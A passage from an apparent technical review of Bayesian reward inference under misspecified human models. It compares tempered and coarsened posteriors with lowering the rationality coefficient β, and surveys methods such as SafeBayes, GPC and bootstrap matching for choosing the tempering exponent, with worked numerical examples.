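average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The divergence is between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts for their true reward. The theorem assumes that the log-likelihood has a curvature of at least c everywhere and that the behaviour determines the reward uniquely.

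For the judge who favours length, the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time at the true gap of 1.0, but A actually wins 80%. The divergence is 0.013. If reward gaps can range from −2 to 2, c is 0.077, and the formula gives an error of at most 0.58. The actual error is 0.386.

The bound is less useful when the model's discount factor is wrong. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but the multiplier can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, their formula gives an upper bound of 500. Even a divergence of 1 would be a large difference in behaviour, so this bound excludes almost no realistic errors.

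Their experiments are more informative. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer one. The person either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred reward grew with the difference between real and assumed behaviour, but less than proportionally. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, including in a version with demonstrations from ten people. The inferred reward steadily improved as the human model came closer to those people's behaviour.

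These results are encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate exploit could hardly arise. Hong and colleagues also used single best guesses, so their experiments show how far the estimate moves but not whether a posterior would have been uncertain enough.

### A person who looks only a few steps ahead

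Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, calculated exact posteriors for simulated people with various biases in 20 small random worlds, each with 64 candidate reward functions. They scored each posterior by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. A learner that kept a uniform prior would score ln 64 = 4.16. Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational sometimes gave a worse score than this, so observing the person lowered the probability the learner gave to the true reward.

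They illustrate this with a short-sighted person in a 5 × 5 grid, with one reward near the bottom and another further away at the top. The person plans no more than four steps ahead, so only the nearer reward affects their choices. If a learner assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and takes both rewards into account, it concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, even though the top reward could be far more valuable to the person.

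Exact inference makes this mistake quickly. Suppose the learner starts with equal probabilities for two possibilities: either the top reward is much larger than the bottom one, which is true, or the two rewards are equal. Under the Boltzmann model, a trip to the bottom has a probability of 10% in the first case and 90% in the second, so each trip multiplies the odds against the truth by nine. After three trips, the odds are 729 to 1, and the posterior is concentrated on the wrong possibility.

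Chan and colleagues found that even a rough model of the person's bias could help a lot. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true when the person had a short planning horizon and the learner assumed that the person heavily discounted the future.

If the learner models a person's bias correctly, biased behaviour can reveal more about their reward function than rational behaviour. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences, and the posterior's log loss was 1.38, almost the same as the prior's. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, and the log loss fell to 0.69. So the problem in the grid was that the learner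 didn't account for short-sightedness, not the short-sightedness itself.

### Why the results don't contradict each other

The pessimistic theorems of Skalse and Abate concern the worst case. A single pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the learner would do well with almost all others. Hong and colleagues exclude many of these pairs by assuming that behaviour determines the reward. They also measure error by squared distance, whereas Skalse and Abate use STARC, which ignores the size of rewards. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together by squared distance but as far apart as possible under STARC. Doubling every reward counts as an error only under squared distance.

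In the detour example, the person's choices reveal only how much better the detour is than the direct route, which is 0.8 at their discount factor of 0.90. The three separate rewards remain uncertain, so the posterior is a long ridge of reward combinations that all give a difference of 0.8. But the learner calculates the difference with a discount factor of 0.91, which puts the ridge in slightly the wrong place.

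With a cost of 90 and a payment of 102, the learner would calculate a difference of 1.82 for the true rewards, which is 1.02 too high. After 100 choices, the standard deviation across the ridge is about 0.22, so the true rewards are almost five standard deviations away. If the first leg instead costs 0.9 and the second pays 3, the detour is still worth 1.8, but the discrepancy is only 0.03. The standard deviation wouldn't shrink to that size until the learner had seen about 5,000 choices.

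The extreme example therefore needs large rewards that almost cancel, and a prior that favours rewards near zero makes such rewards improbable. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards can remove some of their counterexamples, provided that the true reward is still allowed. Long tasks are riskier even with ordinary rewards, because discounting compounds. For a reward 50 steps away, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90 would infer only 58% of the reward's true value.

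The short-sighted person in the grid doesn't fit the assumed model even approximately, so the large error there is consistent with the gradual improvement that Hong and colleagues observed. Their results suggest that a modest error in the human model often produces a modest error in the reward. But the exact posterior keeps narrowing as data accumulate, so even a modest error in the reward will eventually be many times larger than the stated uncertainty.

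## What does tempering change, and is it the same as assuming a noisier person?

A tempered posterior slows this narrowing by giving the data less weight:

tempered posterior ∝ P(D | R)^η × P(R).

Tempering with η = 1 is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. Tempering differs from lowering the rationality coefficient β, which assumes a noisier person whose choices reveal less about what they want. In the example with 80 wins out of 100, η = 0.25 and β = 0.5 give the same standard deviation but different estimates of the reward, and only tempering makes the system less sure that A is better than B.

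### Bayes' rule as a minimisation

Raising a likelihood to a power may look like an arbitrary change to a law of probability. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, justify it by deriving Bayes' rule in a different way. Suppose someone may choose any distribution q over reward functions, and wants one that fits the data without straying far from the prior. They could choose the q that minimises

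E_q[−ln P(D | R)] + KL(q‖prior).

The first term is the average loss, and the second is the divergence from the prior. Their sum is the negative evidence lower bound from variational inference, so minimising it brings q as close as possible to the exact posterior. Here q can be any distribution, so the minimiser is the exact posterior.

For example, suppose A wins 8 of 10 comparisons and the reward gap is either 0 or 1.386, with equal prior probability. The losses for these two gaps are 6.93 and 5.00. Putting all the probability on 1.386 gives a total of 5.70, because the divergence adds ln 2 = 0.69. Staying at 50:50 gives 5.97. The lowest total is 5.56, with 87% of the probability on 1.386, which is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. If the loss counts for only a quarter as much, the total is lowest with 62% on 1.386, which is the tempered posterior with η = 0.25.

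The loss doesn't have to be a log-likelihood. For any loss and any positive weight w, the minimiser is

q(R) ∝ P(R) × exp(−w × loss(R, D)),

which is the general form of generalised Bayes. Bissiri and colleagues also prove that the divergence in the second term has to be Kullback–Leibler if updates are to be coherent, meaning that the result is the same whether the data arrive all at once or in batches.

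For example, a designer who distrusts the Boltzmann rule could count the choices that a reward function gets wrong. With 80 wins for A, this loss is 20 for every positive gap and 80 for every negative gap. At w = 0.05, the data multiply the odds that A is better by e³, or about 20. The data don't affect the relative probabilities of a gap of 1 and a gap of 3, so beliefs about the size of a positive gap come entirely from the prior. With this update, the designer assumes less about how people make mistakes but also learns less from those mistakes.

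The weight is also harder to justify for such a loss. Jewson points out that the scale of a likelihood is fixed because probabilities must add up to 1, but nothing fixes the scale of a general loss. Doubling the loss narrows the posterior without changing the best-fitting reward.

The derivation allows tempering but doesn't give a reason for it. Bissiri and colleagues aim to learn about the best-fitting parameter, so they consider the log-likelihood correctly scaled even when the model is wrong. Someone who wants to know the person's true reward needs a separate argument for setting η below 1.

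### Conditioning on data near those observed

In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) suppose that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that follow the model exactly. They condition on the ideal data being close to the recorded data and call the result a coarsened posterior. Ordinary Bayesian inference instead conditions on the two being identical, which is false under this assumption.

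They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of observed frequencies. Since nobody knows exactly how much corruption to allow for, they give the limit an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. For n observations, the coarsened posterior is then approximately a tempered posterior with

η = 1/(1 + n/α).

The data count as ηn observations instead of n, and this number can never exceed α.

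Their simplest example is a yes/no experiment in which the true success rate is 50% but corrupted records show 51%. They allow for a shift of about 2 percentage points, which corresponds to α = 1,250. As data accumulate, the ordinary posterior eventually rules out a rate of 50%, while the coarsened posterior continues to favour it. When the records instead show 56% successes, the coarsened posterior also comes to reject 50%, because the difference is larger than the allowance.

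In the example with 100 comparisons, η = 0.25 corresponds to an α of about 33. By the same approximation, this α allows for corruption of about 10 percentage points around the observed 80%. The next table compares coarsening to using a fixed η as the number of comparisons grows.

| Comparisons, 80% won by A | Exact posterior, standard deviation | Fixed η = 0.25 | Coarsened, α = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
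| 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

A fixed η is right for judgements that a clerk entered four times each, because the number of real judgements still grows with the number of records. Coarsening suits errors that more data don't remove, such as the judge's preference for longer answers. The divergence in that example was 0.013, so α would be about 77. The standard deviation then never falls below 0.29, and the 90% interval around 1.386 continues to include the true gap of 1.0. But this works only because the designer knew roughly how large the bias was. If the real corruption is smaller than the designer allowed for, the posterior stays wider than it needs to be, which Miller and Dunson call the main disadvantage of their method.

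Because η depends on n, the tempered approximation also loses the batch property that Bissiri and colleagues require. With α = 33, a single batch of 100 comparisons counts as 25, but two batches of 50, each with an η of 0.4, count as 20 each, for a total of 40. The second total is higher because it treats each batch as separately corrupted, and separate corruptions could partly cancel. A system that learns continually would have to track the total number of comparisons and recalculate η, or it would gradually become too confident.

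### Tempering and β under a flat prior

For the 80 wins out of 100, the log-likelihood with a general β is

80 ln σ(βd) + 20 ln σ(−βd),

where d is the reward gap and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Tempering with η multiplies the β = 1 version of this expression by η. The height of the curve changes but its peak stays at 1.386. The curvature falls from 16 to 16η, which is 4 at η = 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5.

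Lowering β stretches the curve horizontally instead. The peak is where βd = 1.386, so at β = 0.5 the estimated gap doubles to 2.773. The curvature, 16β², is again 4, and the standard deviation is again 0.5.

| Setting | Estimated gap | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the gap | 90% interval for how often the person chooses A | Probability that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
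| η = 1, β = 1 | 1.386 | 0.25 | 18% | 73–86% | 1 in 4.5 billion |
| η = 0.25, β = 1 | 1.386 | 0.50 | 36% | 64–90% | 1 in 1,300 |
| η = 1, β = 0.5 | 2.773 | 0.50 | 18% | 73–86% | 1 in 4.5 billion |

Under a flat prior, halving β only rescales the rewards. Every candidate gap doubles, and so do the distances between them, so the relative uncertainty stays the same. A system that asks for help whenever the probability that B is better exceeds 1 in 10,000 would ask after tempering, but lowering β by any amount would not make it ask.

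The two numbers also mean different things. β describes a person. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* derives the Boltzmann rule by assuming someone who accepts falling short of the best option by a certain amount on average, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. In the example, the person picks B 20% of the time. Their average loss is 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.28 per choice at β = 1, and 0.55 at β = 0.5. Unlike tempering, lowering β therefore implies that the reward gap between the options was larger and that the person lost more reward with each mistake.

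Could there be some other kind of noisy person, not described by β, for whom the tempered posterior is exactly right? McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, provide a test. A loss-based update matches ordinary Bayesian inference only if exp(−loss), with the weight included, adds up to the same total over all possible observations for every value of the parameter. In a comparison, the possible observations are a win for A and a win for B, so the total is

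σ(d)^η + σ(−d)^η.

At η = 0.25, the tempered Bradley–Terry probabilities of the two possible answers sum to 1.68 when the reward gap is 0 and 1.61 when it is 1.386. No constant rescales both sums to 1, so no model of how a person answers a single comparison, however noisy, gives the tempered update.

Tempering would be exactly the same as assuming a noisier person if people instead gave numerical ratings with normally distributed errors of known size. Raising a bell curve to the power 0.25 gives another bell curve with twice the standard deviation, and its total area doesn't depend on the true rating.

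For comparisons, tempering is better understood as assuming fewer independent answers from an equally reliable person. With η = 0.25, 80 wins and 20 losses have the same effect as 20 wins and 5 losses. If a clerk entered each of 25 judgements four times, this tempering would give exactly the posterior from the original 25.

McAlinn and Takanashi argue more broadly that when an update fails their test, its result is a rule for spreading choices across options, not a set of beliefs, whereas Bissiri and colleagues present it as a valid update of beliefs. This affects how a designer can choose between human models. Bayesians often compare models by the probability each gave to the data, which is the constant that normalises the posterior. Adding a number that depends only on the data to the loss changes this constant but not the generalised posterior, so the constant can't be used to tell which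 model the data favour. For the clerk's records, the tempered posterior is an ordinary belief about the reward, because it comes from a model of the whole dataset. If a designer picked η = 0.25 because it seemed cautious enough, it is harder to say what a 5% probability means.

### When the size of the rewards is fixed

The change-of-units argument requires a scale-invariant prior. Suppose instead that the gap has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At β = 1, the estimated gap is 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.24. At β = 0.5, the estimate is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 0.42, so the relative uncertainty has hardly changed. At β = 0.1, however, the estimate is 2.40 and the standard deviation is 0.90. The prior makes larger gaps improbable, so the estimate almost stops growing while the standard deviation keeps increasing. With this prior, a low enough β therefore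 makes the system less sure which option is better.

The effect is stronger if the prior fixes the size of the gap completely. Suppose the designer knows that one option is better by exactly 1, but not which one. If A wins 8 of 10 comparisons, the odds that A is better are e^(6β), because A has six more wins than losses. The odds are 403 to 1 with β = 1 and 20 to 1 with β = 0.5. Keeping β = 1 and tempering with η = 0.5 gives exactly the same odds as β = 0.5.

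The Boltzmann formula shows why. Tempering gives the likelihood

exp(ηβ r(chosen)) / [Σ exp(β r(option))]^η,

while multiplying β by η gives

exp(ηβ r(chosen)) / Σ exp(ηβ r(option)).

The numerators are identical, but the denominators differ. In the example with a fixed gap, each denominator is the same for both candidate reward functions, so it cancels. In general the denominators don't cancel, and changing β can then reverse the ranking of reward functions by how well they fit the data, whereas tempering preserves it. With 80 wins out of 100, a gap of 1.386 fits better than a gap of 2.773 at β = 1, whatever the value of η. At β = 0.5, the gap of 2.773 fits better.

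### Experiments with the wrong β

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal and colleagues, contains the most detailed experiments on lowering β. They used 10 × 10 grids in which each square had one of four colours, and a reward function gave each colour a value. They considered only 1,000 reward functions, so they could compute the posterior exactly, and they scaled each function's vector of four values to the same length. The simulated person provided demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop a robot.

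One learner always assumed β = 1, another estimated β beforehand from 20 pieces of feedback on four known reward functions, and a third was given the true β. Each then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward function and acted on the mean of its posterior. The main measure was regret, scaled so that 0 is as good as acting with knowledge of the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random.

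When the person was much noisier than β = 1, the first learner did considerably worse than the other two. When the person was more reliable than β = 1, it did about as well. Ghosal and colleagues give three theoretical results to explain this asymmetry:

- If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function has the highest likelihood at every assumed β. It may share first place with others.
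- After a single choice, a higher assumed β concentrates the posterior on fewer reward functions. They argue this from the two extremes. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and as β grows without limit, it rules out every reward function under which the choice was not the best one.
- If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially with the assumed β. For a mistake that costs them 1, the likelihood is at most 37% at β = 1 and at most 0.005% at β = 10.

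So underestimating β wastes some information, but overestimating it can let one slip nearly eliminate the truth.

The second result depends on the fixed length of the reward vectors. Without it, the learner could have offset a lower β by inferring larger rewards, as in the 80-of-100 example, and would have been no less sure which colours the person preferred. The advice to err towards a low β is therefore good for a system whose possible rewards have a fixed size, but a low β may not make a system cautious when its prior allows rewards of any size.

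Regret also can't show whether the posterior's spread was right. Underestimating β left regret about the same but increased the squared error in the rewards. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that this is because adding a constant to every reward may not affect behaviour. Shrinkage probably contributes too, because a flatter posterior averages over reward vectors that point in more varied directions, which brings its mean closer to zero. This increases the error in the rewards, but multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which route is best. A posterior could therefore have very poor coverage and still lead to low regret.

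Estimating β also helped with some kinds of systematic bias. For simulated people who were short-sighted and paid too much attention to extreme rewards, average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the estimated β, and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. Estimating β didn't help with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. For these people, the best β varied more from one reward function to another, so the value estimated during calibration didn't carry over.

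A small user study gave similar results. Seven people each provided five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult, because the robot moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person did nothing. Estimating β from four of the reward functions improved inference about the fifth from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It did not clearly improve inference from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was larger when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, and trials by the same person are probably correlated, so the p-values may overstate the evidence.

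### A different β for every comparison

A single β can't distinguish a careful answer from a careless one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison used to train a reward model. A language model first estimates the probability, b, that the person's answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The method then sets

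β = σ(k(θ − b)),

where θ is a threshold and k determines how sharply β falls around it. On their larger dataset they used θ = 0.4 and k = 30. An answer with b = 0.2 then gets a β of 0.998, and one with b = 0.6 gets 0.002, so the method keeps most answers almost unchanged or practically discards them.

They simulated the biased feedback by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. After training on this feedback with β = 1 for every comparison, a language model answered under 2% of 2,900 test questions correctly. With a separate β for each comparison, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 42.4% before this training.

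Horter and colleagues also tried using the same β for every comparison, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The results were as bad as with β = 1. The change-of-units argument predicts this, because a uniform β only rescales the learned rewards, so the biased answers still rank highest. Random values of β didn't help either, which suggests that the improvement came from knowing which answers to distrust.

That knowledge came from outside the preference data. For the 21 types of bias that the judging model identified with over 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with training at β = 1. For the four types it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each type to correct cases where the judge systematically confused the biased answer with the unbiased one. Real raters'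 biases may be harder to recognise than those in a dataset built to elicit them.

The per-comparison β multiplies the reward gap inside σ, so it is not a tempering exponent. The difference would matter for intermediate values. Near a gap of zero, an answer with β = 0.1 adds only 1% of the usual curvature, while an answer tempered with η = 0.1 adds 10%. When the value is close to 0 or 1, both methods effectively drop or keep the answer. The experiments therefore support filtering out suspect answers, whether through β or η. They can't show any effect on the posterior's spread, because the reward model produces only a single best estimate.

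### Tempering in reward inference

A literature search of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning found no work that tempers a reward posterior to correct overconfidence. The search did not cover every neighbouring field, such as preference-based bandit problems, so there may be examples elsewhere.

The closest method, by Topper and colleagues, uses a tempered likelihood both to search for rewards that depend on history and to choose the final answer, by comparing all the candidates at the lowest temperature of the search. Their reasons show that η and β have different effects. They found that a low β could make the true reward function look less plausible than one that fitted the behaviour worse, so they set β to 50. Tempering then preserved the prior's influence without changing how the reward functions ranked by fit. In the coffee task, lowering β to 50/300, or 0.17, instead of tempering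 would have given the same numerators in the Boltzmann formula, but it could have brought back the wrong ranking.

*Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (2022), a theoretical paper that covers preference-based learning, uses a tempered posterior over environment models, with an exponent of at most 1/2.

The case for tempering reward posteriors is therefore indirect. The theory applies to any likelihood, but the evidence that tempering helps comes from other statistical problems, such as the corrupted yes/no experiment. The experiments on β concern rewards, but they resemble tempering only when the size of the rewards is fixed. They also measure how well the system acts rather than how often its intervals contain the truth.

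## How is the tempering exponent chosen when the true reward is never seen?

A designer who decides to temper a reward posterior still needs a value for η. Giving η a prior and updating it on the data, the usual Bayesian treatment of an unknown number, doesn't work. Every probability in the Bradley–Terry model is below 1, and raising it to a lower power brings it closer to 1. At η = 0 every dataset has a "probability" of 1, so the tempered likelihood is always highest where the data have no effect on the posterior. Martin and Syring (2022) give a more general reason in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum, so the data carry no direct information about η.

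The tempering exponent η has to be chosen using some further requirement. McAlinn and Takanashi ask anyone who tempers to state which property η should secure, such as coverage or safe prediction. The main procedures for choosing η are designed for different properties and can give very different values for the same data.

### Four procedures

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, set out four of them. SafeBayes, by Grünwald and van Ommen, judges η by sequential prediction:

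1. Pick a candidate η between 0 and 1.
2. Go through the records in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the records so far.
3. Calculate the log loss of every parameter value on the next record, and average these losses over the posterior.
4. Add up the averages for all the records.
5. Repeat for other candidates, and keep the η with the lowest total.

The aim is to choose η low enough that the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameter value. Grünwald and van Ommen found that an ordinary posterior may not do this under some wrong models, because a mixture of poor parameter values can predict better than the best single one.

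Holmes and Walker instead match expected information. They measure how much an observation changes the slope of the log posterior, square the change, and average it over the prior. Tempering multiplies this information gain by η². They choose η so that the expected gain from the real data equals the gain an ordinary Bayesian would expect if the fitted model were true:

η = √(expected gain under the fitted model / average gain in the real data).

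Lyddon and colleagues choose η so that the tempered posterior is about as concentrated as a set of bootstrap estimates. A bootstrap imitates collecting the data again by reusing the existing records. Their version gives every record a random weight, finds the parameter value that best fits the weighted records, and repeats this many times. The spread of these values shows how much the estimate would vary between datasets. With a single unknown, such as one reward gap, the large-sample answer is η = H/J, the curvature divided by the variance of the slope.

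Syring and Martin's generalized posterior calibration (GPC) aims directly at coverage:

1. Find the best-fitting value for the original data.
2. Create many new datasets by drawing records from the original with replacement.
3. Compute the tempered posterior for each new dataset at the current η, and its 90% interval.
4. Count how many of these intervals contain the best-fitting value from step 1.
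5. If the share is below 90%, lower η. If it is above 90%, raise η. Then return to step 3, taking smaller steps each time, until η stops changing.

### The clerk's records

The 100 records that are 25 judgements entered four times each need η = 0.25. The table shows the exponent each procedure would choose, calculated by hand for a reward gap with a flat prior. Information matching needs a proper prior, but its results here hold for any proper prior. The last column treats the four copies of each judgement as one unit.

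| Procedure | What it aims at | η from single records | η from whole judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Low loss on the next record | 1 | 1 |
| Information matching | Expected information gain | 1 | 0.5 or higher |
| Bootstrap matching | Variation between datasets | 1 | 0.25 |
| GPC | Coverage under resampling | About 1 | 0.22 to 0.31 |

Resampling single records breaks up the copies, so some judgements appear five times and others three. The share of wins then varies only as much as it would with 100 independent answers. At η = 1, 90% of the resulting intervals contain the original estimate of 1.386, so GPC does not adjust η.

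When GPC resamples whole judgements, the share of wins varies twice as much. Only 55% of the intervals contain 1.386 at η = 1, compared with 93% at any η between 0.22 and 0.31. Just above 0.31, coverage drops to 86%. Coverage changes in jumps because 25 judgements allow few distinct results.

SafeBayes fails here for a different reason. With a flat prior on the gap, the average predicted chance that A wins the next comparison equals A's share of wins so far, at every η. Lowering η only spreads the posterior around that average, which raises the average loss whatever the next answer is, so SafeBayes picks the highest η it allows. Information matching correctly lowers η with whole judgements, but its square root keeps η from going below √0.25 = 0.5.

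Getting the correct answer therefore requires knowing which records belong to the same unit, as it did for the sandwich covariance. Martin and Syring's theory allows any dependence within a unit but assumes that different units are independent.

### Wu and Martin's comparison

Wu and Martin ran the four procedures on simulated data with known answers. In one experiment, they fitted a linear regression that assumed equally noisy observations to data whose noise depended on the first predictor. In the most severe version, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for the highest 5% of that predictor's values, 0.1 for the middle 90% and 0.01 for the lowest 5%. The next table gives the average η and the coverage of nominal 95% regions over 1,000 datasets.

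| Procedure | η, 100 records | Coverage | η, 400 records | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPC | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Information matching | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Bootstrap matching | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

The estimates were equally accurate under all four procedures, so the choice of η affected only the spread. The procedures gave more similar results with milder differences in noise or with heavy-tailed errors, although bootstrap matching often set η too high in small samples.

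In another experiment, Wu and Martin used a cruder loss and compared only SafeBayes and GPC. They estimated the improvement in a medical measurement above which patients say they feel better, and the loss counted the patients that a threshold misclassified. This resembles counting the choices that a reward function mispredicts. SafeBayes set η to about 0.98 at every sample size, and the coverage of its 95% intervals was 81% with 100 patients, 70% with 200 and 59% with 400. GPC lowered η from 0.50 to 0.29 as the sample grew, and its coverage stayed between 93% and 95%.

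These results favour GPC when the goal is coverage, but GPC was designed for that goal and Martin is one of its inventors. Wu and Martin acknowledge that no one has proved that GPC delivers valid coverage, and *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) notes that a related bootstrap criterion can fail in some settings. In that paper's tests, raising a calibrated η by a factor of 2 or 4 caused substantial under-coverage.

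### Cost, and one exponent for several quantities

GPC requires a new posterior for every resampled dataset and every η it tries. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (Tanaka, 2026) reports a median of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 posteriors, depending on the problem. ValueWalk takes 13 minutes to draw a thousand effective samples from one posterior on the 144-state grid, so computing that many posteriors would take about 9 to 90 days on one machine.

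Sugasawa (2026), in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting*, reuses one set of posterior samples. The method gives the records random weights instead of redrawing them, then reweights the existing samples to match. It runs MCMC again only when η has moved so far that a few samples carry most of the weight. An extension gives each group of records its own η and pulls the values for small groups towards the others. In reward learning, the groups could be individual raters. Sugasawa gives a heuristic argument for the method but no formal guarantee of coverage.

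Tanaka's method needs only two posteriors. The first is used to calculate each record's influence on the quantity of interest, measured by the covariance between that quantity and the record's loss. The sum of the squared influences estimates the variance of the posterior mean across datasets. The η for the second posterior is the current η times the posterior variance divided by this estimate. For the clerk's records at η = 1, the posterior variance and the sum over single records are both 0.0625, so η stays at 1. If the losses within each judgement are added together before the influences are calculated, the sum rises to 0.25 and η becomes 0.25. In simulations without copied records, the coverage of Tanaka's 95% intervals was generally close to 95%, though somewhat low for quantile regression.

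The method requires the user to name a single quantity because different quantities can need different exponents. In a regression adapted from Wu and Martin's, Tanaka calculates that the first coefficient alone needs an η of about 0.27. For the person who presses the wrong button 20% of the time, the formula η = H/J gives 0.87 for the gap between A and C and 1.25 for the position of B relative to their midpoint. Any single value makes at least one of the two intervals too narrow or too wide.

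*Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) states that one η can match all the variances and correlations only if J is proportional to H. It proposes shifting and stretching the posterior samples instead, by different amounts in different directions, so that their covariance matches the sandwich covariance. With enough data, the result does not depend on the η used to draw the samples. An agent that will face many different decisions cannot name in advance a single quantity to calibrate η for, so this approach seems to suit it better than any choice of η. The approach still needs the right units to calculate J.

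### Why prediction says little about η

Another test is to hold back some choices and see which η predicts them best. If A has won 80 of 100 comparisons and the prior is flat, this test fails, because the predicted chance that A wins the next comparison is exactly 80% at every η. Lowering η from 1 to 0.25 doubles the posterior standard deviation, but no single held-out comparison can favour one value over the other.

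McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for a wide class of models, including wrong ones. As the data accumulate, the posteriors for all values of η in a fixed positive range concentrate near the best-fitting parameter value, so they all give nearly the same predictions as that value. Most of the remaining uncertainty about the next observation comes from its own randomness, which η doesn't change. When they chose η by cross-validation (predicting each observation from the rest) in small samples, they usually got zero or infinity, and an infinite η ignores all uncertainty about the parameter.

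η can also matter for prediction when data are scarce. A person who chose A in their first three comparisons may still sometimes prefer B. An infinite η would predict A with certainty, and any finite η with a sensible prior would predict better.

Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, tracked data-driven choices of η in samples of up to 5,000 observations. With a correct regression model, Bayesian cross-validation chose an effectively infinite η about half the time, and otherwise a value that shrank towards zero as the sample grew. When the model left out a relevant predictor, the chosen η shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the data counted as about the same number of observations whatever the sample size. With SafeBayes, the chosen η settled near a constant in both cases.

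The model fixed the noise variance at 1, but the missing predictor raised the real variance to 2. η probably shrank because a smaller η widens the posterior, which spreads out the predictions and compensates for the missing noise. But the remaining coefficients could still be estimated accurately, and the formula H/J gives an η of 0.5 for their intervals at every sample size. The η chosen by cross-validation improved the predictions but greatly overstated the uncertainty about the coefficients.

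Checking whether simulated data resemble the real data can be just as uninformative. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) analyses a rule that picks the lowest η at which the data pass such a check. For a linear model with normal errors and a standard uninformative prior, the result of the check is either the same at every η or fixed before anyone sees the data. The rule then usually picks the lowest candidate value. In Le's simulations, the rule's 90% prediction intervals contained 97–99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from η = 1 or from held-out data.

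Predicting many held-out observations jointly gives some information about the tempering exponent η. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, compute a posterior for η from held-out data in two ways. One scores each held-out observation separately and aims at prediction. The other scores the joint probability of all of them, which favours posteriors that cover the best-fitting parameter value. They note that their analysis fixes the training set and lets the held-out set grow, whereas McLatchie and colleagues let the training set grow without limit.

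The joint score can still be weak evidence. If A wins 80 of 100 training comparisons but 70 of 100 held-out ones, the joint probability of the held-out answers is only 1.4 times as high at η = 0.25 as at η = 1. The two win rates give only one observation of how much the estimate varies. The designer would also have to keep all copies of a judgement on the same side of the split, or the held-out answers would agree too well with the training answers.

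### Cold posteriors

For neural networks, the best predictions have often come from an η above 1, which makes the posterior narrower than Bayes' rule does. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect, after the temperature T = 1/η. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) discusses the experiments by Wenzel and colleagues that drew attention to the effect. In those experiments, Bayesian networks with cold posteriors predicted better than ordinarily trained networks, but could do worse at T = 1. Some experiments raise only the likelihood to the power η, and others raise the prior to that power too.

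Researchers disagree about what causes the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues considered several explanations, including a poor prior over the network's weights, and objected that a cold posterior counts the data more than once. Wilson and Izmailov doubt that the prior is seriously wrong. They reply that every network is a misspecified model, so it would be surprising if T = 1 were exactly the best setting. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites work in which the effect depended on the network's architecture.

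Wilson and Izmailov also suggest that cooling may make up for having too few samples. In a network with 10 million weights, each with a posterior standard deviation of 1, the average of 10 independent samples is typically √(10,000,000/10) = 1,000 away from the posterior mean. Averaging samples from a colder posterior typically gives a point closer to that mean, so those samples may predict better even if T = 1 gives the right uncertainty.

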